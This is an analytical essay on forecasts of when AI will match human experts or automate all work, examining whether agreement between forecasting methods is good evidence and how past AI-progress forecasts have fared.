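The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, gives much earlier dates. Its closest match to LEAP's AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, gives a 35% to 65% chance that such AI arrives before 2028. The estimate is based on several extrapolations and a model of how AI speeds up AI research. The median falls between 2027 and 2028 or soon after, depending on which end of the range is used.

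| Forecast | When made in 2026 | Median year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, white-collar work | November | About 2028 | About 2 years at most |
| Metaculus, AGI | February | 2033 | 7 years |
| LEAP superforecasters, AGI before 2100 | April–May | 2047 | 21 years |
| LEAP experts, AGI before 2100 | April–May | 2050 | 24 years |

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts are about 22 years apart, less than a third of the 69-year gap between the survey's two wordings in 2023. As a ratio of waiting times, however, the difference between the methods is much larger than the difference between the wordings. The LEAP experts' wait of 24 years is 12 times the AI Futures Project's wait of two, while the survey's longer wait of 93 years is 3.9 times its shorter wait of 24. With the correction for LEAP's condition, the gap between the methods grows to about 29 years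 and the ratio to more than 15.

Without the AI Futures Project's forecast, the spread is 17 years and the ratio is 3.4, close to the ratio between the survey's wordings. How much the methods appear to agree in 2026 therefore depends heavily on whether this one forecast is included. There is no good reason to leave it out, because its event is among the closest to LEAP's and Lifland and colleagues describe how they reached their numbers. But it comes from a handful of people, while each of the other rows combines many forecasters.

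The definitions probably don't explain much of this gap. Outperforming top experts is harder than outperforming the 90th percentile, so the AI Futures Project would presumably expect the capability in LEAP's definition at least as early as the one in its own. LEAP also requires a commercial release, a limited cost and the agreement of most panelists. These conditions could add time, but they would add about 20 years only if the system stayed unreleased, unaffordable or unrecognized for that long.

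The assumptions behind the forecasts matter more. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, though they presumably think such a slowdown is possible, since they are urging companies and governments to bring one about. LEAP's questions included no such assumption, so its panelists may have allowed for regulation, war or a shortage of investment.

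The six months between the forecasts matter too. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier than before. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027.

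The LEAP panel's expectations may have shifted as well. In the spring, its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. A new LEAP survey on AGI would show how much of the 22-year gap comes from comparing a spring forecast with an autumn one.

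### When to count years and when to compare ratios

The result for 2026 depends on the choice of scale, so that choice needs a justification independent of which answer one prefers. Counting years suits decisions about things with a fixed lifetime. A government planning a railway that will operate for 60 years should care a good deal whether machines can do all human work after 24 years or after 93, because only the first date falls within the railway's life. The difference between two and 24 years matters less, because the railway would spend most of its life in a world with such machines either way.

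For a five-year program to retrain office workers, the comparison is reversed. If AI can do all white-collar work in two years, the program will be obsolete before it finishes. If that takes 24 years, the program has time to be useful, so the 22-year gap changes the decision. Another 69 years would give it far more time to be useful but wouldn't change the decision. Ratios tend to reflect this sort of problem better than differences, because they are large when one of the dates leaves little time to act.

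Ratios also measure disagreement about the speed of AI progress better than gaps in years do. Suppose two forecasters agree on how far AI has to go, but one thinks progress is twice as fast. That forecaster will predict half the wait, however far AI has to go. As AI improves, the gap between their forecasts in years will shrink even if neither changes their mind about the speed, while the ratio will stay the same.

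This matters when comparing the 2023 survey with the forecasts of 2026. Across the three rounds that Grace and colleagues report, the wait for FAOL was roughly three to four times as long as the wait for HLMI. If the HLMI wait fell to 12 years and the ratio remained 3.9, the gap between the wordings would fall from 69 years to about 35, even though respondents would be no more consistent than before. The 22-year spread of 2026 likewise looks small next to 69 years partly because everyone's dates are now nearer.

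Ratios between forecasts become unreliable when one of the waits is very short. The start of 2028 is two years away counting by calendar year, but less than 14 months away from November 10, 2026. Using 14 months would raise the ratio between the LEAP experts and the AI Futures Project from 12 to about 20, even though no forecast has changed. A forecaster who expects AGI in a month and one who expects it in a year also differ by a factor of 12, but for most purposes they agree.

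A third option, which avoids both problems, is to choose a year that matters for some decision and compare the probabilities of arrival by then. For 2050, Epoch AI's five judgment-based forecasts range from 40% to 63%, a difference of 23 percentage points. In the 2022 survey, the probability was 40% for HLMI and 10% for FAOL, a difference of 30 points. The judgment-based forecasts were again closer together than the answers to the survey's two wordings, but by much less than the comparison of 22 years with 104 suggests. With the model-based forecasts included, the range is 8% to 63%, a difference of 55 points.

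As of 2026, the most useful year for comparing LEAP with the AI Futures Project is 2027. The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the chance by the end of 2027 must be lower, and is probably much lower. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance by the end of 2027. The two forecasts therefore differ by at least 15 percentage points, and more likely by 30 to 60, for a date little more than a year away. For comparison, the 2023 survey's two wordings differed by a little over 30 points for 2047, when the chance of HLMI reaches 50% and the chance of FAOL is still below 20%.

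## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

When two forecasting methods give nearly the same waiting time, their agreement supports the date only if the methods tend to go wrong in different ways. A survey may be wrong because respondents misread the question, and a computing model because it poorly estimates the brain's computation. These mistakes don't push both methods toward the same wrong year, so a year that both give is more likely to be near the truth than a year that only one gives. This extra support is called corroboration. Forecasters can easily assume that two methods have different errors, but this is hard to check.

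### Models with different false assumptions

The population biologist Richard Levins made an early case for this kind of reasoning in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every mathematical model of an ecosystem contains simplifications that biologists know to be false, so a result may reflect the simplifications rather than the biology. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification.

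Levins's example is the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model allows only two kinds of environment, and another allows a continuous range. Both models show which population would be best adapted, but leave out whether inheritance could produce it. He therefore added a third model, with one gene in two variants, which supported the same claim.

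He also gave an example of agreement that proved nothing. Two quite different models implied that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller populations on average. But in both models, a high growth rate *r* also made an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended *r* to mean. Even in the simpler model, a small change can reverse the result. If outside predators kill a fixed share *p* of the population in each period, its size *x* changes at the rate

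dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px,

where *K* is the number that the environment can support. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when *r* is larger.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, expressed the benefit of independent methods as a probability. If each of *m* methods has a chance *p* of leading us astray, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them do is *p* to the power *m*. Three methods that each fail 30% of the time all fail together only 2.7% of the time. By contrast, an argument with three steps that must all hold, each with the same 30% chance of failure, succeeds only 34% of the time. (The 2.7% is not yet the probability that a shared answer is wrong, because that also depends on how plausible the answer was beforehand.)

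This calculation depends on the methods being independent. Wimsatt describes a case in which biologists had good reason to think their models were independent but were wrong. Nearly all the mathematical models implied that natural selection between groups of organisms, as opposed to between individuals, rarely matters much in evolution. The biologist Michael Wade then tested this on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that selection between groups could overwhelm selection between individuals.

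Wade reexamined twelve of the models. Most of their simplifications differed, but five assumptions recurred. Each model made at least three of the five, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker. One, for example, effectively assumed that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more.

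The modelers included both supporters and skeptics of group selection, so a wish for a particular answer can't easily explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals, and he calls the result illusory robustness. Checking whether the modelers had different opinions or worked in different places would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether agreement between false models means anything

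Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that Levins never made clear what independence means. Levins's models can't be fully independent, because he requires them to share a biological assumption, so learning that one gives a result makes it more likely that another will too. Independence also can't mean that the truth of one model has no logical bearing on the truth of another. If a model that assumes random mating is true, one that assumes mating between similar individuals must be false.

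They also asked the more basic question of why agreement should count for anything when we know that all the models are false. If we knew that one of them was true, a result they all implied would have to be true. I think the reply has to be that a false model can still be right about the quantity of interest, just as a map with the wrong colors can show distances correctly. But agreement between particular models can't establish that they are right about that quantity.

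In climate science, a rough survey of six leading journals, cited by Schupbach (2018) in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, found 118 articles since 1990 whose authors drew confidence from agreement between models. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considered arguments for three claims about what follows when models agree on an interesting hypothesis about future climate change: that the hypothesis is likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, and that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. She concluded that the climate models of the time did not meet the conditions for any of the three. Her conclusion does not affect other evidence for a hypothesis, such as physical theory and past observations.

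The philosopher Corey Dethier accepts much of this but thinks the problem lies in agreement itself. He argues that agreement is an unreliable guide when the hypotheses are compatible with one another, as overlapping ranges are. Suppose three methods give median years of 2097, 2098 and 2099 for an event. They all agree that it will probably happen by 2100. Three other methods, with median years of 2040, 2045 and 2105, disagree about this. Yet the second set may well be better evidence that the event will happen by 2100, because two of its three medians are more than 50 years before that date.

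### Sources that are probably unreliable

Agreement between methods can count as evidence even if the methods are not trustworthy. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model sources that may be unreliable, meaning that their reports are unrelated to the truth. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen in any of ten decades. A forecasting method has a 30% chance of being reliable, in which case it gives the right decade. Otherwise it gives one at random.

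If a method predicts a particular decade for the event, the probability that the event will happen in that decade rises from 10% to 37%. If a second, independent method predicts the same decade, the probability rises to 76%, and a third raises it to 94%. Each method was probably unreliable before we saw its prediction, but unreliable methods would rarely have predicted the same decade.

If the second method merely copied the first, the probability stays at 37%. Less intuitively, consulting the same method twice can be better than consulting two different ones. If the first method runs again and names the same decade, the probability rises to 83%. A method that answers at random would repeat itself only one time in ten, so the repetition is good evidence that the method is reliable. Bovens and Hartmann use results of this kind to argue that more varied evidence does not always give more support.

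The result assumes that an unreliable method gives a new random answer each time it is run. Many faulty methods repeat the same error instead. A miscalibrated thermometer gives the same wrong temperature all day, and a survey question that leads people to give dates that are too late this year will probably do the same next year. If the fault always produces the same answer, running the method again leaves the probability at 37%. Repeating a method therefore tests for random faults but not fixed ones, so using different methods is most valuable when fixed faults are the main worry.

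### Agreement that rules out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks philosophers have relied too much on independence. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the motion was peculiar to the large, cylindrical pollen he was using, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. After many more experiments, the physicist Jean Perrin concluded that invisible movements within the fluid were pushing the particles.

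Brown's experiments were far from independent, because two trials with different pollens used the same water, lighting and way of suspending the grains. If one trial was misleading, the other probably was too. The second trial was still worth doing, because it could have shown that the motion was due to the shape of the first pollen.

On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when it can discriminate between the favored explanation and a rival that earlier results did not rule out. The new method should be very likely to give the same result if the favored explanation is true, and very unlikely to do so if the rival is true. The amount of support depends mainly on how probable the rival was beforehand. Suppose the favored explanation has a probability of 50%, the rival 30%, and all other possibilities 20%. A result that eliminates the rival and is equally likely under all the remaining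 possibilities raises the favored explanation to 50/70, or 71%. If the rival had a probability of only 5%, such a result would raise the favored explanation from 50% to 53%.

We can test a set of agreeing forecasts by asking, for each method, which mistaken explanation of the earlier dates it could have exposed. A second survey with the same question could show that the first sample was skewed by chance, but not that the question was misleading.

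Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account has limits when the agreeing methods are models. One reason for caution is that Brown's experiments observed something in the world, whereas running another model shows only what follows from another set of assumptions. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen holds that agreement between models can confirm a result by strengthening its indirect links to empirical evidence, but need not make the result highly probable.

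### Separating the method from the thing measured

Psychologists met the same problem when measuring personality. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes a way to see how much of a score comes from the method. It treats every test as a combination of a trait, such as honesty, and a method, such as ratings by classmates. It recommends measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

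Two measures of children's honesty should correlate strongly, even when the methods differ, if the scores reflect the trait. But if the scores reflect the method, ratings of honesty and courtesy by the same classmates will correlate strongly whatever the children are like. In Campbell and Fiske's invented example, two traits correlate at 0.51 when measured by the same method and at 0.22 when measured by different methods. If the tests are about equally reliable, the difference indicates how much the shared method contributes.

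Real data were often worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. How strongly two scores correlated depended much more on whether they came from the same method than on whether they were meant to measure the same trait.

Campbell and Fiske define **reliability** as agreement between very similar methods and **validity** as agreement between very different ones. They treat the two as ends of a continuum because independence between methods is a matter of degree. A test that gives a child the same score every Monday is reliable, but it may be measuring how children respond to tests rather than what it was designed to measure.

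They also require measures of different things to give different results. A test of "social intelligence" failed this requirement because its parts correlated with a test of general mental alertness at least as strongly as with one another, so high agreement counted against the test. Researchers could see this only because they had measured more than one trait. With a single trait, a high correlation between two tests could come from the trait or from a shared method.

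### A model of the errors in a forecast

We can apply the same division to a reported waiting time:

log reported waiting time = log true waiting time + method error + wording error + sampling error.

The logarithms are natural, and using them makes errors proportional. An error of 0.2 makes the reported wait about 22% too long, and an error of 0.7 makes it about twice as long as it should be. Method error comes from anything that affects every version of a method, such as a tendency among AI researchers to be optimistic about AI. Wording error is specific to one way of asking the question. Sampling error comes from which people happened to answer. In an extrapolation, noise in the data corresponds to sampling error, and the choice of threshold or definition corresponds to wording.

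Suppose the errors are independent and have no tendency to be positive or negative. With *k* methods, *v* wordings for each method and *N* respondents in total, spread evenly, the variance of the average error is

σ²(method)/k + σ²(wording)/(kv) + σ²(respondent)/N.

Adding respondents reduces only the last term. Adding wordings reduces the second term but not the first, and adding methods reduces both. The next table assumes illustrative standard deviations of 0.5 for method, 0.4 for wording and 1.0 for individual respondents.

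| Design | Respondents | Standard deviation of the total error | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method, one wording | 100 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| One method, one wording | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| One method, four wordings | 100 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Four methods, one wording each | 100 | 0.34 | 1.4 |

With these figures, a hundredfold increase in respondents achieves almost nothing, while three extra methods with no extra respondents nearly halve the error.

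The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the methods' errors are independent. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation *ρ*, then *k* methods count as only k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, four methods count as 1.6, and no number of methods counts as more than two. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a war or an unexpected discovery could change the true waiting time, and no method can account for an event that nobody foresees.

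### What a reading of 25 years can show

Suppose that a survey gives a waiting time of 25 years, and we want to know whether the true wait is 25 years or 50. If the total error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the reading favors 25 over 50 by a factor of

exp((ln 2)² / 2σ²).

With σ = 0.2, the factor is about 400, so someone who had thought the two values equally likely should now be more than 99% confident in 25. With σ = 0.7, the same survey answer gives a factor of about 1.6, and that person should be only 62% confident. A reader who considers only the narrow sampling error and forgets the other errors will use σ = 0.2 when 0.7 may be right.

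A second method can strengthen the evidence. If σ is 0.5, one estimate of 25 years favors 25 over 50 by about 2.6 to 1. Two independent methods that both give 25 years favor it by 6.8 to 1. The ratio is 3.6 to 1 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and it stays at 2.6 to 1 if they share the same error.

The two independent methods can provide this much support without agreeing. If one gives 20 years and the other 31.25, their average on the logarithmic scale is still 25, and together they favor 25 over 50 by the same 6.8 to 1. When we already know how large the errors are, the support comes from having two readings, and their closeness adds nothing. When we are unsure about the errors, closeness is evidence about them. It may mean that the methods are more accurate than we thought, as with the unreliable sources that named the same decade, or that their errors are not independent.

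### Agreement that is too close

Independent methods with substantial errors should usually disagree. If two methods' errors each have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural log of the forecast wait, the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The chance that the longer forecast is no more than 20% above the shorter is only about one in five. The chance that three such methods all lie within 20% of one another is 3.6%, and for four it is about 0.6%.

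When methods agree more closely than their known errors allow, the agreement itself needs an explanation. Suppose we start with a 20% suspicion that the methods share a source, which would make them agree this closely nine times in ten. If two methods agree to within 20%, the suspicion should rise to a little over half. If three do, it should rise to about 86%. (This takes the errors of 0.5 as given. If we might have overestimated them, part of the probability should go to the methods being better than we thought.)

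Selection can produce the same pattern even if every method is independent. Among five independent methods with errors of 0.5, at least one pair will agree to within 20% about nine times in ten, so an analyst who tries all five and publishes the closest two will usually have a match to report. A milder kind of selection happens when people look for mistakes only in results that surprise them. A forecaster who expects 2045 will probably check the inputs again if the model gives 2150, but may not if it gives 2045.

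The best-known case of data that fit too well is Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance in peas. In 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher compared Mendel's counts with the ratios his theory predicts. Chance alone should make the counts differ from those ratios, and Fisher measured the differences with a chi-squared statistic. It should have been around 84 for the data as a whole, but it was about 42. He put the probability of a fit at least this good at about 7 in 100,000.

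In one group of experiments, Mendel wanted to know how many plants with a dominant trait, such as green pods, also carried the recessive version. His theory predicted two thirds, or 400 of the 600 plants he tested. To classify each plant, he grew ten of its offspring and looked for the recessive trait. This method would miss some carriers, because each had a 5.6% chance (0.75^10) of producing ten offspring without the trait. Mendel should therefore have counted about 378 carriers, but he reported 399.

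That difference could be chance, since it is less than two standard deviations. But together with the overall fit, it suggests that something biased the counts toward the expected answer, even where that answer was slightly wrong. Fisher suspected an assistant who knew what Mendel hoped to find. Others have defended Mendel, and selection may explain part of the pattern, since Mendel wrote that he had repeated the experiment with the largest deviation and got a result closer to the prediction. His theory was right, but the excessive agreement is a reason to give these counts less weight as evidence for it.

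Physicists have a standard check for agreement in either direction. The Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, compares the scatter of several measurements with the errors that the experimenters report. For *n* measurements x₁, …, xₙ with reported errors σ₁, …, σₙ and a weighted average x̄, it is

R = √[ (1/(n − 1)) Σ ((xᵢ − x̄)/σᵢ)² ].

A ratio near 1 means the measurements differ about as much as expected from their estimated errors. If it is well above 1, the experimenters have probably underestimated their errors. If it is well below 1, they have overestimated them, or the measurements are not independent.

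The Birge ratio also works for waiting times if we take logarithms first. Three forecasts of 15, 25 and 42 years, each with an error of 0.5 in the natural logarithm, have a ratio of about 1.0. Independent methods of that accuracy would typically differ by this much, even though it looks like serious disagreement. With the same errors, forecasts of 24, 25 and 26 years have a ratio of 0.08, and independent methods would agree at least that closely less than 1% of the time.

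Birge's own work shows that a stable value can mislead experts. In 1941 he reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometers per second, with an uncertainty of 4. He was pleased that the value had at last become stable. The modern figure is 299,792, four times his stated uncertainty away.

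## Does survey instability undermine agreement between methods?

A survey may agree with another forecasting method about when machines will be able to do all human work. That agreement seems to be weaker evidence if changing one word in the survey question would have produced a date decades later. This argument has four premises.

1. The differently worded questions are about the same event.
2. If answers about one event move by decades with the wording, they can't fix its date more precisely than that.
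3. People who say that the survey agrees with another method rely on the answers to one wording.
4. The answers to the other wordings would not have agreed.

Therefore, the survey's agreement with other methods adds little support to a particular date.

This conclusion applies only to the survey, so the other methods together could still support a date. The stronger conclusion, that agreement between forecasting methods is weak evidence in general, requires a fifth premise: that the other methods are about as unstable as the survey. The ESPAI data can't show whether this is true.

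### If the questions are about different events

The first premise is beyond serious doubt for the two question formats, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI. It is more debatable for tasks and occupations. The definitions imply that FAOL can't come later than HLMI, but some respondents probably took "task" to mean a short, well-defined piece of work.

One defense of the survey is that HLMI and FAOL are different events, so their dates of 2047 and 2116 don't conflict. This removes the instability, but if respondents had a narrower event in mind for HLMI, then 2047 supports another method's date only if that method also forecasts the narrower event. LEAP's definition of AGI, for example, refers to both occupations and tasks. If those two words made respondents imagine different events, it is hard to say which of the survey's dates to compare with LEAP's.

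Critics in online discussions of these surveys add that people who read the same words may imagine different events. One respondent may think a machine can do a task if it succeeds half the time, while another requires it to fail as rarely as a professional does. These two people can then give the same year while predicting different events. ESPAI's definition reduces this problem by requiring machines to do better than human workers, but respondents still have to remember that doing better includes reliability.

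### Which dates people compare

Grace and colleagues compare their results with four judgment-based forecasts, from Metaculus, Cotra, Samotsvety and Karnofsky, which range from 2039 to 2060. They describe the HLMI results as similar and add that the FAOL dates were later, so they report both the agreement and the disagreement. Most writers who cite the survey's dates give only the HLMI date, so the third premise is true of them.

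The 2022 round is the closest in time to those four forecasts. Its FAOL date of 2164 is more than a century after the latest date among them, so the fourth premise is clearly true for occupations. The premise is doubtful for question format. In 2022, people asked for years put HLMI in 2051, within the range of the four forecasts, while people asked for probabilities put it in 2068, eight years after the range ends. In 2023, the two formats gave 2040 and 2057, both within the range.

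The argument is therefore less conclusive than it seems when 2047 and 2116 are simply quoted side by side. Switching from tasks to occupations removes the agreement between methods, but it may also change the event being forecast. The two question formats certainly ask about the same event, and switching between them hardly affects the agreement. The argument still holds if most of the 69-year gap comes from framing, which is likely given the late dates respondents gave for the single job of AI researcher.

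FAOL had the later date in the first round, so everyone who has chosen between HLMI and FAOL since then could know which date they were choosing. This weakens another defense of choosing HLMI, which is that "human-level AI" usually refers to what machines can do and only indirectly to jobs. It would be a good defense if people had settled on HLMI before seeing the answers.

### How much an unstable answer is worth

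The second premise is too strong if it means that unstable answers are worthless, because even a source that is often wrong can make a claim slightly more likely by confirming it.

The error model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the survey's 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL are two readings of the same true waiting time. Their difference suggests a typical wording error of about 0.96 in the natural logarithm, although an estimate from only two readings is very uncertain. With that error, the 24-year reading favors a true wait of 25 years over one of 50 by only 1.3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 57% confident in 25 years.

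But someone who counts the first reading has no reason to ignore the second. The second reading, 93 years, favors a wait of 50 years over one of 25 by 2.1 to 1, so the two readings together favor 50 years by about 1.5 to 1. If the wordings concern the same event and neither is known to be better, the survey as a whole is slight evidence against a wait of about 25 years, even though people usually cite it for that result.

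Pooling the answers to the different wordings is another way to get a usable date from the survey, since some of the wordings' errors may cancel. But the pooled median that Adamczewski calculated, 2073, is 13 years later than the latest of the four forecasts that Grace and colleagues used for comparison. So although pooling may well make the survey more accurate, it removes most of the survey's agreement with the other methods. This doesn't count against Adamczewski, who wanted a fair summary of expert opinion and did not use it to confirm anyone else's forecast.

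Katja Grace's defense of the survey doesn't depend on agreement between methods either. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she lists inconsistent answers first among the survey's serious limitations. She points out that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the guess down. She argues that where there are no trustworthy models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. She advises against acting on the exact numbers and thinks the best response to the forecasts is often urgent, more dedicated analysis.

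I find this persuasive, and it is compatible with the argument's modest conclusion, because a rough estimate can be the best one available for a decision and still be too rough to use as a check on another.

### Survey forecasts that have come due

The calculation with two readings assumed that nobody knows which wording is better. If we knew, we could use the answers to that wording and ignore the rest. The best evidence would be a track record of past forecasts. HLMI and FAOL have no such record yet, but ESPAI also includes questions about narrower milestones, many of which AI has now reached.

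In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander graded 32 of these milestones in 2023. By his count, the median answers from the 2016 survey were too early for six milestones and too late for six, which suggests no bias in either direction. The respondents had expected AI to write good high school history essays in 2023, and he judged that it did. His grading is partly subjective. He treats transcribing accented speech as achieved when scoring the 2016 answers but not when scoring those from 2022. His table also seems to contain at least eight milestones that arrived late or had missed their date.

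The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate. Nine of the same 32 milestones had been reached by 2023, all before the median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached that soon. Some had been reached even before the survey. For example, an AI system beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

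The count of nine milestones early and none late exaggerates the problem, because the earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. Counting arrivals before the 10% date is more informative. If the respondents had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early, and eight already had. Excluding the three reached by 2021 leaves at least five out of 29. This still suggests that the respondents expected progress to be too slow, but nearly all of those five came from a single product, so they are closer to one independent observation than to five.

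Alexander thinks the 2016 respondents may have been partly lucky. He suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, and give the same one whenever they are asked. If so, forecast dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between that and no change. The medians in his tables support his suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. If respondents think in round waiting times, a forecast date will look accurate when the survey happens to take place the right number of years before the event.

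The most striking miss concerns mathematics. In 2023, AI Impacts added an item about solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". The item comes after HLMI in the chart of that year's forecasts, so the respondents as a group expected machines to do every task better than people before they could solve one such problem. Todd reports that the median answer in the December 2024 survey was about 2054.

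In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven problems to be solved.

The 2024 respondents expected a wait of about 30 years, but the actual wait was 21 months, 17 times shorter. Their error was probably even larger, because the survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs *could* implement it within a year, and the item may have met that standard well before September. A strict grader might ask how much human help went into any particular proof, but Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

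### Reviews of other forecasters

Other groups have also made forecasts that can now be checked, and most of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

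Todd's review covers the 18 months to October 2026. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The main exception to these underestimates was the leaders of AI companies, whose forecasts were slightly too fast.

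The 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025 did better. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
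| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of these forecasters came from AI Digest's newsletter and social media followers, and they were unusually confident of rapid progress. Half expected HLMI by 2030, using the same basic definition as ESPAI. They were too optimistic about one benchmark, close on two and too pessimistic about the other two. Even this group predicted only about half of the actual revenue.

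### Whether the record favors the earlier format

If forecasts have usually been too late, the question format that produces earlier dates should have been more accurate. In 2016, for example, people asked for a year gave 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images of unfamiliar objects, while people asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2026. Alexander judges that AI achieved this in 2021.

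The record as a whole is less helpful than this example. The medians in Alexander's tables seem to come from people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. If so, the 2022 answers were too late even in the format that usually gives earlier dates, and answers in the other format would probably have been even later. That makes the fixed-probabilities format less wrong, but any rule that shortened the waits, such as halving every answer, would also have scored better on these events. Because the events arrived earlier than predicted, a better score on them doesn't show that one format gives people better access to what they know.

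A fair comparison also has to include milestones that AI did not reach by the forecast date. In 2016, respondents asked to name years were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and Alexander found that it had not. If respondents asked to give probabilities were less confident about such milestones, that should count in their favor.

The 2016 survey now makes such a comparison possible, because one of its fixed-years questions asked for the chance of each milestone within ten years, a period that ends in 2026. Someone could grade whether AI has reached each of the 32 milestones and compare the results with the probabilities that people gave for 2026. Among people asked for years, the median date was 2026 or earlier for 28 of the 32 milestones. If those dates were well calibrated, AI should have reached at least about 14 of the 28 by now.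 By Alexander's more generous grading, it had already reached 11 in 2023. A final total near 14 would support the dates from people asked for years, and a total near 28 would mean that even those dates were generally too late.

The date of the forecast for truck drivers has also arrived. Both formats gave a 50% chance that the job would be fully automatable by 2026, so the outcome can't help us choose between them. A single forecast of 50% is also equally compatible with either outcome.

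### From single tasks to full automation

The record is even less useful for choosing between tasks and occupations. Suppose we concluded from the milestones that researchers' waiting times are generally four times too long. Dividing both 2023 waits by four would put HLMI in 2029 and FAOL in 2046, but the second wait would still be nearly four times the first, and the correction wouldn't show which wording to trust. The corrected HLMI date would also no longer match the forecasts of 2039 to 2060 that it was supposed to support.

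It is also unclear whether such a correction should apply to full automation, which depends on the task that takes longest to automate. If machines would learn 99 of a hundred tasks within ten years and the last one in 50, learning the first 99 in five years would still leave full automation 50 years away. It would come sooner only if whatever sped up the other tasks also sped up the last one.

Some of the forecasting errors seem to have a common cause. Todd says he erred because AI progress sped up in 2024 and he expected the new trend to continue only in part. This faster progress could well extend to untested tasks. But forecasts about the wider economy have held up better than forecasts about benchmarks. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. This is only weak evidence about FAOL,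 which excludes the time employers need to adopt machines. The lack of effects could mean that machines still can't do some essential parts of most jobs, or only that firms are slow to adopt them.

Respondents expected HLMI to arrive before the proof of a Millennium problem, but their ordering of milestones is too unreliable for such a proof to suggest that HLMI is close. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach milestones and the order in which it reached them. The task they expected soonest was Angry Birds. The early proof shows that mathematics was easier for AI, relative to other work, than the respondents thought, but it gives much less information about surgery or management.

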